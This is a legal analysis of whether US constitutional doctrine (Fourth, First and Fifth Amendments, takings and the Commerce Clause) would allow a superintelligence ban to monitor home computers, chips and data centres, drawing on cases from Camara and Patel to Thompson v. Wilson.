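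A warrantless inspection of such a business is reasonable if it meets the three conditions of the *Burger* test. The state must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade. Warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work. The law must also be certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant, which means that it makes clear that owners should expect inspections and limits when, where and how widely inspectors may look.

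In *Patel* the Supreme Court kept this exception narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotelier who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Five justices struck down the inspection power because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. Officers could easily meet this requirement with an administrative subpoena, a written demand that the recipient can challenge, and a judge would become involved only if the hotelier objected. An officer who reasonably suspected that the hotelier would tamper with the records could seize them in the meantime, as Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court strikes down ordinance authorizing warrantless searches of hotel records* explains.

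The city also argued that hotels are a closely regulated industry. The majority replied that the Court had recognised only four such industries: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining, and running an automobile junkyard. It thought that hotels posed no comparable danger to the public. Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* reads the decision as cutting back the earlier doctrine. Lower courts disagree about how far it did so. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit said that it and the Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth appears to require it. Supporters of a superintelligence ban could accept either approach, because their case rests entirely on danger.

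*Patel* also helps people challenge a monitoring law as a whole. Los Angeles relied on the *Salerno* rule about facial challenges and pointed out that some inspections would be lawful anyway, because the officer had a warrant or the hotelier agreed. The Supreme Court disregarded those inspections because officers do not need the ordinance to carry them out. By the same reasoning, a statute that let officials inspect home computers without a warrant could not survive merely because some owners would consent.

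### Special needs

Courts also allow searches without individual suspicion when the government has a "special need" beyond ordinary crime control and getting warrants would be impracticable. They then weigh how much privacy people could expect, how far the search intrudes on it, how serious and immediate the government's concern is, and how well the search addresses that concern.

The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to railways in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railway companies to take blood and urine from crews after serious accidents, even when no one suspected them of drinking or taking drugs. The Court upheld the rules because an impaired driver can kill many people before a supervisor notices, and alcohol leaves the blood while officials wait for a warrant. The rules also left officials so little discretion that a judge would have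 had almost nothing to decide. The justices stressed that the tests were meant to prevent accidents, not to collect evidence for prosecutors. They did not decide whether the rules would be valid if prosecutors routinely used the results.

In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Court rejected a Georgia law that required candidates for high state office to pass a drug test. Georgia had no evidence that its politicians took drugs. The test would also have caught few drug users, because candidates could choose a date within a 30-day window and abstain beforehand. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that blanket searches may be reasonable where the risk to public safety is "substantial and real", and gave airport screening as an example.

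A government that wanted to monitor home computers could face both of Georgia's problems. First, it would have to show that someone could do dangerous work on such a machine. It could not show this today, but it may be able to within a few years if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. Second, it would have to show that monitoring works. A careful offender could avoid monitoring by keeping an old computer off the network, much as a candidate could pass Georgia's drug test by not smoking marijuana for a month.

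A search without suspicion can be unconstitutional because of its purpose, even if it is effective. In 1998 Indianapolis set up roadblocks where officers stopped cars, looked in through the windows and led a drug dog around them. They stopped 1,161 vehicles and made 104 arrests, about half of them for drugs. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court held the roadblocks unconstitutional because their primary purpose was to detect ordinary crime. It distinguished them from the sobriety checkpoints it had approved ten years earlier, which removed an immediate danger from the road. It also said that a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would be treated differently.

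The most useful decision for a government is probably *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), from the Second Circuit. After the London bombings of July 2005, New York police began searching passengers' bags at some subway stations. They chose passengers by a fixed numerical rule, looked only for explosives, and could not read papers or ask for anyone's name. Passengers who objected could leave the station. The court upheld the programme even though the police knew of no specific plot and the passengers had a full expectation of privacy in their bags. It accepted expert testimony that unpredictable searches make an attack harder to plan, and did not ask for statistics on how many bombers the searches would deter.

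A yes-or-no attestation would resemble these bag searches because it would check for one dangerous thing, treat everyone alike and not involve reading anyone's papers. The main difference is that it would reach computers in people's homes. It would also be harder to refuse, because anyone who did would have to give up owning a computer, whereas a passenger who refuses a bag search can take a bus instead.

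The Supreme Court has been much more cautious about homes. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), it allowed New York to stop paying welfare to a mother who refused a caseworker's visit, but she could refuse without being prosecuted. In *Griffin v. Wisconsin* (1987), it let probation officers search a probationer's home without a warrant, but he was serving a sentence and they had reasonable grounds to suspect him. Neither decision gives much support to compulsory checks on the homes of people who have neither sought state benefits nor committed a crime.

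### Meters, trucks and boats

Courts have ruled on several schemes in which a device reports automatically to the authorities. The device most like a home computer is the smart electricity meter in the Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The city, which owned the local electricity utility, replaced old meters with ones that took a reading every fifteen minutes, and it stored the readings for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless transmitter, but that meter collected the same data for someone to retrieve by hand.

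Appliances draw power in recognisable patterns, so the readings can show when people sleep, eat and go out, and which machines they own. The court therefore held that collecting the data was a search. It rejected the city's argument that residents had volunteered the information by buying electricity, writing that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all". Kerr (2018) noted in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that the ruling, which relied on *Kyllo*, might last only until smart meters come into general public use.

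The Seventh Circuit still ruled against the residents. It presumed at first that the search was unreasonable, then weighed the residents' privacy against the benefits of a modern grid, such as faster repairs and cheaper power when demand is low. The utility's staff collected the data without entering anyone's home, and the city had promised not to give customers' data to the police without a warrant or court order. The readings were also unlikely to lead to a prosecution because, as the judges noted, using too much electricity was not a crime in Naperville. The judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave police or other officials easier access to them.

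A government could cite *Naperville* to argue that the state may collect data from every home in a city without suspecting anyone, though nearly all the facts that led the court to uphold the meters would be missing under a superintelligence ban. The banned activity would be a serious crime, and officials would want the data to find the people committing it.

In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016), the Seventh Circuit held that officials could reasonably inspect truck drivers' electronic logs without a warrant because trucking has long been closely regulated. Federal law has limited drivers' hours since 1935, and drivers recorded them on paper logs that were easy to falsify. In 2012 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require electronic devices that connect to the engine and log driving time automatically. The final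 rule covered about 3.5 million drivers. A drivers' association argued that the devices amounted to an unconstitutional search, but the court did not decide whether they were a search. The Supreme Court declined to hear the drivers' appeal in June 2017, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2017).

The Department had limited what the devices recorded. The devices made an entry when the engine started, when the driver went on or off duty, and once an hour on the road, and they recorded the truck's location only to within a mile. The drivers had argued that the law required fully automatic devices. The Seventh Circuit thought that only constant video or monitoring of the driver's body could make the recording fully automatic, and called such methods "breathtakingly invasive".

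In 2011 the same court threw out an earlier version of the trucking rule because officials had ignored a statutory instruction to make sure that companies did not use the devices to harass drivers. The charter-boat rule in *Mexican Gulf Fishing* failed for similar reasons. The Department of Commerce required small boats that take tourists fishing in the Gulf of Mexico to report their position at least once an hour, every day of the year, even when the owner was using the boat for pleasure. The equipment cost $3,000 plus $40 to $75 a month, so the first year's cost would have been 13% to 15% of the roughly $26,000 that a typical owner earned.

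The Fifth Circuit set the rule aside in February 2023. The judges held that Congress had not authorised it and that the government gained almost nothing from it, because captains already had to report where they were going and what they caught. The government's lawyer could not name one captain who had lied. Officials had also misread Fourth Amendment objections in the public comments as concerns about trade secrets. Two of the three judges added that charter fishing is not closely regulated and that the rule very likely violated the Fourth Amendment, but they expressly left the constitutional question undecided. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, had earlier called the trial court's decision to uphold the tracking rule "quite sound".

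Congress could avoid most of the problems in these two cases by requiring the monitoring in a clearly worded statute and telling the agency to collect evidence that the monitoring is necessary. Congress did so for trucks in 2012, and the next rule survived a court challenge. If Congress did the same for computers, a court would have to decide the constitutional question that the Fifth Circuit avoided.

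In *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), the First Circuit considered mandatory tracking of lobster boats whose owners were not suspected of wrongdoing. Maine requires lobstermen with federal permits to carry a tracker that records the boat's position every minute while it is moving, even on a family outing. The state wants the data to manage the fishery and to keep endangered whales from becoming entangled in fishing lines. Courthouse News reported that the trackers could also record sound, although Maine denied using that function.

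The lobstermen argued that the state could manage with less, for example by tracking boats only in federal waters or recording positions less often. The judges replied that under the *Burger* test, the state must show that it needs searches without warrants, but can then choose any method that reasonably serves its purpose, even if a less intrusive one exists. They accepted that continuous tracking strained the usual limits on time, but noted that automatic tracking could not be used to single anyone out and that the device reported only time and position. They did not apply the Supreme Court's decisions on phone location data because those cases concerned criminal investigations. A lobsterman who broke the rule faced a fine of at least $100 and the suspension of his licence.

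inversecondemnation's *New cert petition govt gpsing your boat is warrantless search* (2026), a post from the firm that represented the fisherman Frank Thompson, described his appeal to the Supreme Court. He argued that other appeals courts apply the rule against physical trespass to administrative searches too. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson*, on the libertarian think tank's brief supporting him, warned that any agency could now put permanent trackers on every industry that courts have called closely regulated. The Supreme Court turned the case down on 5 October 2026, leaving about 1,200 Maine lobstermen under surveillance, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026). A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent. Still, the justices had decided *Chatrie* three months earlier and could have told the First Circuit to reconsider in the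 light of it, and they did not.

The lobster decision supports monitoring less than it appears to, because each side had conceded a crucial point. Maine accepted that the trackers carried out a search, and the lobstermen accepted that their industry was closely regulated. Thompson tried to withdraw the second concession on appeal, but the judges would not let him. Maine's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) emphasised the concessions when urging the Supreme Court not to take the case. Owners of home computers would not concede that they belong to a closely regulated industry.

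### Is owning a computer like entering a regulated trade?

Every vehicle monitoring scheme that courts upheld applied to people who needed a licence or permit to earn a living and knew that the state supervised their trade. Someone who buys a computer to play games has not entered a trade. The Fifth Circuit asks whether officials have a history of inspecting the industry without warrants, how extensive the regulation is, whether other states have similar schemes, and whether the industry would threaten the public if unregulated. For home computers, a government could argue only the last point.

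The government also could not avoid the problem by defining the industry as "computing" or "artificial intelligence". The Fifth Circuit refused to treat charter boats as part of commercial fishing because they took only about 0.2% of the Gulf catch. It cited a Tenth Circuit decision that the rules for trucking companies did not apply to a man driving a pickup truck. The difference between a hobbyist with two graphics cards and an AI company is much like the difference between that driver and a trucking company.

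Guns are a helpful comparison because they are dangerous and many Americans keep them at home. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Supreme Court let federal agents inspect a gun dealer's locked storeroom without a warrant. The Court has never suggested that agents may inspect the homes of the dealer's customers without one. A legislature could fairly easily subject chip sellers to similar inspections, but the sellers' customers would keep the protection that gun owners have.

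Data centres would be easier to regulate in this way than homes, even though the industry is young. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Supreme Court said that a long history of regulation is not essential, because otherwise the state could never inspect a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant, however carefully it designed the inspections. A company that trains large AI systems under a federal charter would fit that description well.

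A legislature might then try to extend inspections to homes by requiring a licence for any chip above a certain capacity and making inspection a condition of the licence. Courts have accepted something similar for businesses run from home. In *Rush v. Obledo* (1985), the Ninth Circuit let California inspect family day-care homes without a warrant, but only while they were looking after children. The same reasoning might apply to someone who rents out computing power from a rack in the garage. For everyone else, requiring a licence to own an ordinary computer would be a way to take away a constitutional right, and if it worked for computers, it would also work for phones and cars. The lobstermen's supporters fear this outcome. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court excluded hotels for a similar reason, because a narrow exception would otherwise swallow the rule.

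### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments have faced a related problem in arms control, since forbidden weapons can be made in ordinary buildings. Louis Henkin's *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958) considered whether the Constitution would allow international inspectors to examine American factories, laboratories and homes. He thought it left considerable room for inspecting industry but posed more difficulty for inspecting private houses. He wrote nine years before *Camara*, when it was not yet clear that a routine inspector needed a warrant.

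The question became urgent in the 1980s, when the United States proposed a chemical weapons ban with inspections at very short notice. In a 1988 law review article, *Arms Control Inspection*, David Koplow saw serious Fourth Amendment obstacles to letting inspectors go wherever they wished. In another article that year, *Constitutionality of Warrantless On-Site Arms Control Inspections in the United States*, Edward Tanzman was more hopeful that a carefully limited scheme could do without warrants.

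Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, international inspectors make routine visits to plants that handle listed chemicals. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge" inspection of any site on the other's territory, which could in principle include a house. The inspected state must allow as much access as it can, but it may take account of its constitutional duties on searches and property.

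The US Senate insisted on warrants when it approved the treaty, and Congress put the requirement into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Officials must first ask the owner or occupier for consent. If the occupier refuses a routine inspection, officials need a *Camara*-type administrative warrant. They must show a judge, among other things, that the treaty subjects the plant to routine inspection and that inspectors selected it by the treaty's procedures. If the occupier refuses a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause and describing the place to be searched and the things they want to find.

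If Congress followed this model for a superintelligence ban, data centres would be treated like the chemical plants. They would declare their chips and receive routine visits, and a judge would authorise entry if the operator objected. A private home would be treated like the site of a challenge inspection, so officials would need evidence about the owner to enter against the owner's will. The United States could carry out the short-notice inspections in MIRI's draft treaty on the same terms.

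The Act makes it harder to argue that warrants are impracticable whenever the danger is grave, because Congress decided that inspectors could wait for a judge even though chemical weapons can kill thousands of people. It does not prove that the Constitution requires this much protection. Congress may have given occupiers more than a court would have required, and no court has had to rule on a challenge inspection, because no state asked for one in the Convention's first 25 years.

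### The inspection powers in the data centre bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), a U.S. Senate bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026, sets out inspection powers in much less detail. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs and energy. To check compliance, the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and conduct inspections, and could also make future permits depend on compliance. Operators would provide quarterly data on matters such as water, energy, noise and wages, and the bill does not mention the content of anyone's computation.

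The subpoenas are consistent with *Patel*, since a recipient can object before a judge. The bill grants the power of inspection in only two words, and it does not require a warrant, limit how often inspectors may come, or set out a procedure for when an operator refuses to let them in. The mining law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Dewey* was much more precise. It required at least four inspections a year of an underground mine and two of a surface mine, and inspectors had to go to court if a mine owner turned them away.

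A court would probably uphold the power but require warrants. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an Idaho businessman refused to let a federal safety inspector into the working area of his plumbing and electrical firm. The statute authorised inspections without mentioning warrants. The Supreme Court held that inspectors needed a warrant to enter if the owner objected, and inspectors have followed that rule since.

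The bill is clearly about industrial sites. One part of its definition covers facilities that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either very powerful server racks or liquid cooling. The other part has no minimum size and covers any site whose equipment is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. Applying that part to a spare room would be hard to justify today. An official might try if a few household graphics cards could one day do what a data centre does now, but would then need a warrant under *Camara* for any home whose owner refused.

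### Can monitoring be regulatory if offenders go to prison?

S. 4214 prescribes no prison sentences, but the later Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets a maximum of 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison would be awkward for a government lawyer arguing that monitoring is a regulatory matter and has little to do with crime.

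In *Camara* the Supreme Court insisted on a warrant partly because cities enforced their housing codes through the criminal courts. The ruling in *Naperville* depended on the low risk of prosecution. *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) would be the most damaging decision for the government. A public hospital in South Carolina had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and passed positive results to the police. The hospital said it wanted to get the women into treatment and protect their babies. The Court accepted that this was the ultimate goal, but held that the immediate purpose was to collect evidence for the police, who had helped to design and run the programme. A government that monitored computers would also have a good ultimate goal, but courts would ask what it did with the reports.

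The government's best reply is that nearly every danger worth preventing is also a crime. Carrying a bomb onto the subway is a serious crime, but the Second Circuit upheld the bag searches because the police were trying to prevent explosions. Drunk driving is a crime too, and the Supreme Court allows sobriety checkpoints. In *Burger*, the Court said that a state may address a problem through both regulation and criminal law. It upheld the junkyard inspection even though police officers carried it out and the owner later faced charges. On this view, a long prison sentence shows only that the legislature takes the danger seriously. The purpose of monitoring would be to stop a training run before it finished, since prosecution afterwards might be too late to help.

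That reply is strong if the scheme really works that way. The reports would go to a technical agency. If a report came back "no", the agency would ask the owner to repair or update the machine, and would go to a judge if the owner did not. The statute could bar prosecutors from using an attestation as evidence. If the reports went straight to the FBI, the scheme would probably be unconstitutional under *Ferguson* and *Edmond*. Even with a well-designed scheme, the government would have to argue that rulings about roads, stations and junkyards extend by analogy to people's homes.

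### Applying the tests to home computers

A law requiring sellers of powerful chips to record their customers would raise few difficulties. *Patel* left in place a similar duty for hotels to keep a guest register. Officials could obtain the sellers' records with a subpoena that the seller had a chance to challenge. If courts treated sales of these chips as closely regulated, like gun sales, officials might be able to inspect the records without a subpoena.

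The government's best defense of the yes-or-no attestation would be special needs. It could argue that the message reveals very little, that the system treats every owner alike, and that getting a warrant for each machine would be impossible. Its case would be much stronger with evidence that home computers had become dangerous, because *Chandler* requires a real risk. It would also have to let owners object before they faced a penalty, which is difficult when the hardware sends the message automatically. It could give every owner notice and time to apply for an exemption before the reports began. A court might then uphold the attestation, but it would more probably strike it down, because no American court has approved a compulsory check of ordinary homes, without suspicion, to enforce a law with heavy criminal penalties.

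A workload log sent to an authority would be much harder to defend. It would probably need entries more often than every fifteen minutes to reveal a training run, and the Seventh Circuit warned that shorter intervals could change the result in *Naperville*. The truck logs are a poor precedent because they record little beyond working time and rough location, and they come from a regulated trade. A sealed log would again be easier to defend, because officials would have to show a judge evidence about that owner, perhaps from the purchase record or a tip, before reading it.

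Except in an emergency, an inspector would need the owner's consent or a warrant to examine a computer in the owner's home. An area warrant under *Camara* might be enough if the inspector only counted the chips and read a meter of operations performed, since that resembles looking at the wiring. It would be unlikely to allow the inspector to open files, just as housing inspectors do not read tenants' letters. An official who wanted to search a disk for a forbidden model would need a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

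## What other claims could owners and manufacturers bring in US courts?

Owners would rely mainly on the Fourth Amendment to challenge compulsory monitoring, but they could bring other claims, and so could chip makers. Free-speech claims are probably the strongest of these, especially if the law made companies write new software. Claims about self-incrimination and property would push Congress to avoid certain designs or pay for them. An argument that Congress has no power over home computers would probably fail unless the Supreme Court abandoned a 2005 decision. State "right to compute" laws could not stop a valid federal ban.

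### Is software speech?

The First Amendment stops the government from silencing people or forcing them to speak. Whether it covers software became important in the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding precedent.

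In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit likewise held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Governments have usually won on that second point. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat AI regulation, collects several examples. The Second Circuit upheld restrictions on a program that unlocked DVDs, while accepting that code can be partly expressive. A trial court let prosecutors charge an engineer with illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactors, and courts have upheld limits on files for making untraceable guns. The judges disagreed about whether the software was speech, but each time they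 accepted that the government had good enough reasons to regulate what the software did.

### Making companies write monitoring tools

A monitoring law would have to make companies report facts and build the means of collecting them. Lu thinks the reporting requirement is usually lawful. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the duty is justified and not too burdensome. A duty to report customers' names and payment details, or the size and time of a training run, meets that test. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could be misused probably doesn't, because the company would be giving an opinion.

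A seller's record of who bought a powerful chip would therefore survive a speech challenge. A yes-or-no attestation should survive too if "no" means only that the chip exceeded a stated number of operations. The attestation would be harder to defend if the manufacturer had to decide which kinds of training were dangerous.

Lu objects much more strongly to forcing a company to write code that defeats its own security. In the closest case, a federal judge ordered Apple in 2016 to help the FBI get past the security features of an iPhone that a gunman had used. Apple argued that writing the necessary software would be compelled speech, but the FBI found another way into the phone before the courts ruled on that argument.

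Lu argues that Apple's position is even stronger for companies that sell privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let cloud customers hold their own encryption keys and promise that the company cannot read the data. Lu reasons that if the state made these companies build a way in, they would have to contradict that promise. She would therefore apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. National security is a compelling interest, but a back door into every customer's data is much too broad when only a few customers could be training a dangerous model. Those customers might also escape detection by adding their own encryption or dividing a large project into smaller ones.

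The government would reply that it was regulating a product. Lu acknowledges that several commentators think purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment. The government could also cite *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), in which the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold money from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters equal access. The schools had to send emails and post notices for the recruiters, but the Court thought this speech was incidental to a rule about conduct. Congress has also required telephone companies since 1994 to build their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps, although a company need not decrypt a message if it lacks the key.

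The government has the better argument on ordinary attestation. Nvidia already builds attestation into the H100 for its customers, and a rule requiring something similar in its consumer chips would not force it to abandon a public position. Attestation also need not require anyone to break encryption, and Lu recommends chip features that report compliance without revealing the underlying data. Her objection is stronger against a workload log or remote inspection that works only if the manufacturer weakens the encryption on its customers' disks.

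An owner would have a separate speech claim against a detailed log. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to send the state the names of their major donors. The Court reasoned that the rule could discourage people from joining or supporting causes, and that the state collected names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to investigate fraud. A log showing which programs someone ran could also reveal membership of a political or religious group, and the state would be collecting it from millions of people to find a few offenders. The claim is weaker against a count of operations, because a count discloses nothing about anyone's associations.

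### Licensing models and classifying research

A ban would regulate AI itself as well as the hardware, and a private owner could face charges for training or sharing a model. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably does not protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers that result from training. People do not use individual weights to communicate, so Mark and Scher compare them to machine-readable code.

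They expect courts to accept a licensing scheme for releasing models, even if it restricts some speech. A licence requirement is a prior restraint, a government control on speech before publication. Courts allow prior restraints if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. A scheme that does not depend on the content of a model's output may need fewer safeguards and would face only intermediate scrutiny, a looser test that requires the law to be substantially related to an important public interest.

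Safety tests often depend on the content of a model's output, for example when officials check whether it gives instructions for making a biological weapon, so strict scrutiny might apply. Mark and Scher still think the government could win, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let Congress forbid an American group to train designated terrorist organisations in peaceful dispute resolution. The government did not have to show that an attack was imminent. But they warn that some judges may find the loss of control over AI too abstract, and that the government could argue more easily from the risk of biological weapons. They also think an outright prohibition on development would be legally riskier than a licence, which is a difficulty for a superintelligence ban.

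Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder, which matters because restricting research is an alternative to monitoring hardware. Mark and Scher regard an order not to publish research as a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

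In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government persuaded a trial judge to block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Judges already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher note that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI as of September 2025. They doubt that a speculative danger would be enough, even an existential one.

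Their conclusions deserve some caution. Mark did most of the work as a fellow outside MIRI, under Scher's supervision. MIRI's introduction, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), calls the analysis a starting point because the subject is outside its team's expertise. The study also does not consider monitoring private computers. But its distinction between algorithms and weights would help a government prosecute someone for possessing a forbidden model. The defendant might cite *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), where the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. That argument would fail if weights are not speech. Even if they are, the Court has made exceptions to *Stanley*, such as for images of child sexual abuse.

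### Can a computer incriminate its owner?

The Fifth Amendment says that nobody may be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". To rely on it, a person must show that the state is compelling her, that it seeks testimony, and that the testimony could help convict her. Companies do not have this privilege, so a manufacturer could not use it to withhold reports.

The Supreme Court has interpreted "testimony" narrowly. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), it allowed police to have a doctor take blood from a suspected drunk driver, because a blood sample does not communicate anything the suspect knows or believes. A hardware attestation is more like a blood sample than a confession, because the chip produces the message by itself and the owner need not say anything or even know about it. Courts have reasoned similarly about the constitutional right to confront witnesses,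 holding that a reading a machine produces automatically is not a statement by a person.

The result could change if a law required the owner to take part, for example by certifying each month that her computer complied or by enrolling it under her own name. A signed certificate is plainly testimony. Enrolment is less clear, but it may amount to admitting that she owns and controls the computer. In *United States v. Brown* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that agents had compelled testimony when they made a suspect unlock a phone with his thumb, because doing so showed that he controlled the phone and could open it. The Ninth Circuit had treated a forced thumbprint differently in *United States v. Payne* (2024), comparing it to taking fingerprints at a police station.

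This dispute matters most for inspections. An official with a valid warrant may find that the owner has encrypted the disk, and state courts disagree about whether a judge can order her to unlock it. In *Commonwealth v. Davis* (2019), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a suspect could not be forced to reveal a 64-character password, since doing so would disclose the contents of his mind. In *State v. Andrews* (2020), New Jersey's highest court held that a sheriff's officer suspected of helping a drug dealer could be forced to reveal his phone passcodes. It reasoned that the state already knew that the phones were his and that he knew the passcodes, so handing them over would tell it nothing new. Even this reasoning would not help an agency that did not know whose computer it was inspecting.

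A duty to register powerful machines could create a more serious problem of self-incrimination. Federal law once required professional gamblers to register and pay a tax, although gambling was a crime in almost every state and the tax authorities shared the information with prosecutors. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a gambler could refuse to register. On the same day, in *Haynes v. United States*, it reversed the conviction of a man who had not registered a sawn-off shotgun, because the duty applied mainly to people who had obtained such weapons illegally and registering meant admitting the crime.

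A law that banned home clusters above a certain size and ordered their owners to register them would have the same defect. The people the government most wanted to find would have a complete defence to a charge of failing to register, because registering would incriminate them. Law-abiding owners could not object on this ground.

The government might invoke the required-records exception. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit wholesaler had to hand over sales records that wartime price controls required him to keep, even though the records helped convict him. The Court later explained that the exception applies when the scheme is essentially regulatory, the person would customarily keep the records, and the records have acquired a public character. The government would have difficulty showing that a hobbyist's workload log meets any of these conditions. The long prison sentences sought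 by the current US bill's sponsors suggest that the scheme is not essentially regulatory, people do not usually keep such logs, and the records of a computer in a spare room have no public character.

Congress could use the simpler solution it adopted for guns after *Haynes*. It made the person who makes or transfers a weapon responsible for registering it, and barred prosecutors from using the information against the registrant for earlier or simultaneous offences. The Supreme Court upheld the revised law in *United States v. Freed* (1971). For computers, the seller could register each new chip, and existing owners could register theirs with a guarantee that prosecutors would not use the registration, or any evidence derived from it, against them. The authorities would still learn where the machines were and could stop a dangerous training run, although they might find it harder to punish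 the owner.

### Must the government pay for firmware and disabled chips?

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. An owner who wins on this ground usually gets money. The Supreme Court explained in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts will generally not block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards.

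Owners of existing machines would cite *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982). New York had required landlords to let a cable television company attach equipment to their buildings. The equipment on Jean Loretto's roof was a thin cable and two small metal boxes, but the Court held that a permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, however small. If a few megabytes of storage count as physical space, compulsory firmware would also permanently occupy part of the owner's device.

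The Court in *Loretto* distinguished the cable equipment from smoke detectors and mailboxes, which the state may require landlords to install, because the cable company owned its equipment and a landlord would own his. If the computer's owner also owned the monitoring component, the government could argue that it was only setting a safety standard. That argument would be even easier to make for new machines, since manufacturers already have to meet many rules about what their products contain. An owner who did win might still receive very little, as New York had set Loretto's compensation at one dollar.

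The government would have to pay much more if it took the chips themselves. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), federal rules required raisin growers to give the government part of their crop, 47% in one year and 30% in the next, to keep prices stable. The Court held that the Constitution protects personal property from physical appropriation just as it protects land. It rejected the government's argument that the growers had agreed to this by choosing to sell raisins. A law requiring people to surrender powerful graphics cards would probably be a taking likewise. If officials collected a million cards worth $2,000 each, the government would owe about $2 billion.

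Disabling the cards could cost the government much less than collecting them. Courts have long allowed governments to prohibit dangerous uses of property without compensating owners, and the Supreme Court has said that owners of personal property should expect new regulation to reduce its value, sometimes to nothing. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), the Fourth Circuit held that Maryland did not have to compensate owners when it banned devices that make guns fire faster. Owners had to get rid of the devices but did not have to give them to the state. A court following that decision could find no taking if an update permanently disabled a graphics card, even though the owner would lose as much as if officials had collected it.

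An update that limited only AI training would be easier still to defend. In 2021, Nvidia sold graphics cards with a similar limiter, which roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum but left games unaffected. If Congress imposed a limit on AI training on cards people already owned, courts would weigh the loss in value, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the rule. Someone who had bought eight cards to train models legally would have a stronger claim than a gamer, who would lose almost nothing.

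An owner might also argue that inspections are a taking, as the access rule was in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, and the Court held that this was a taking because it deprived farmers of their right to exclude people. But the majority said its reasoning did not cover searches that comply with the Fourth Amendment, or reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a permit. The property claim against an inspection would therefore add little to the Fourth Amendment claim.

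### Can Congress regulate a hobbyist's machine?

Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and no clause mentions dangerous technology. Congress would probably rely on its power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. A hobbyist might object that she trained a model at home for her own use and never sold or shared it.

The Supreme Court rejected a very similar objection in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Angel Raich and Diane Monson used marijuana for medical reasons, which California allowed. Federal agents destroyed the six plants Monson grew for her own use. The Court held by six votes to three that Congress could ban even marijuana that nobody sold or took across a state line. Congress needed only a rational basis for thinking that such activity, taken as a whole, substantially affected the national market. The Court relied on a 1942 decision that Congress could limit how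 much wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals.

Home training fits this reasoning well. AI models have a huge national market, and a model trained for private use can be copied and distributed within minutes. A ban that exempted homes would also be easy to evade. Congress could strengthen its position by limiting the law to chips that have crossed a state or national border, as it did with its ban on gun possession by felons. Almost every powerful chip would qualify, since most are made abroad.

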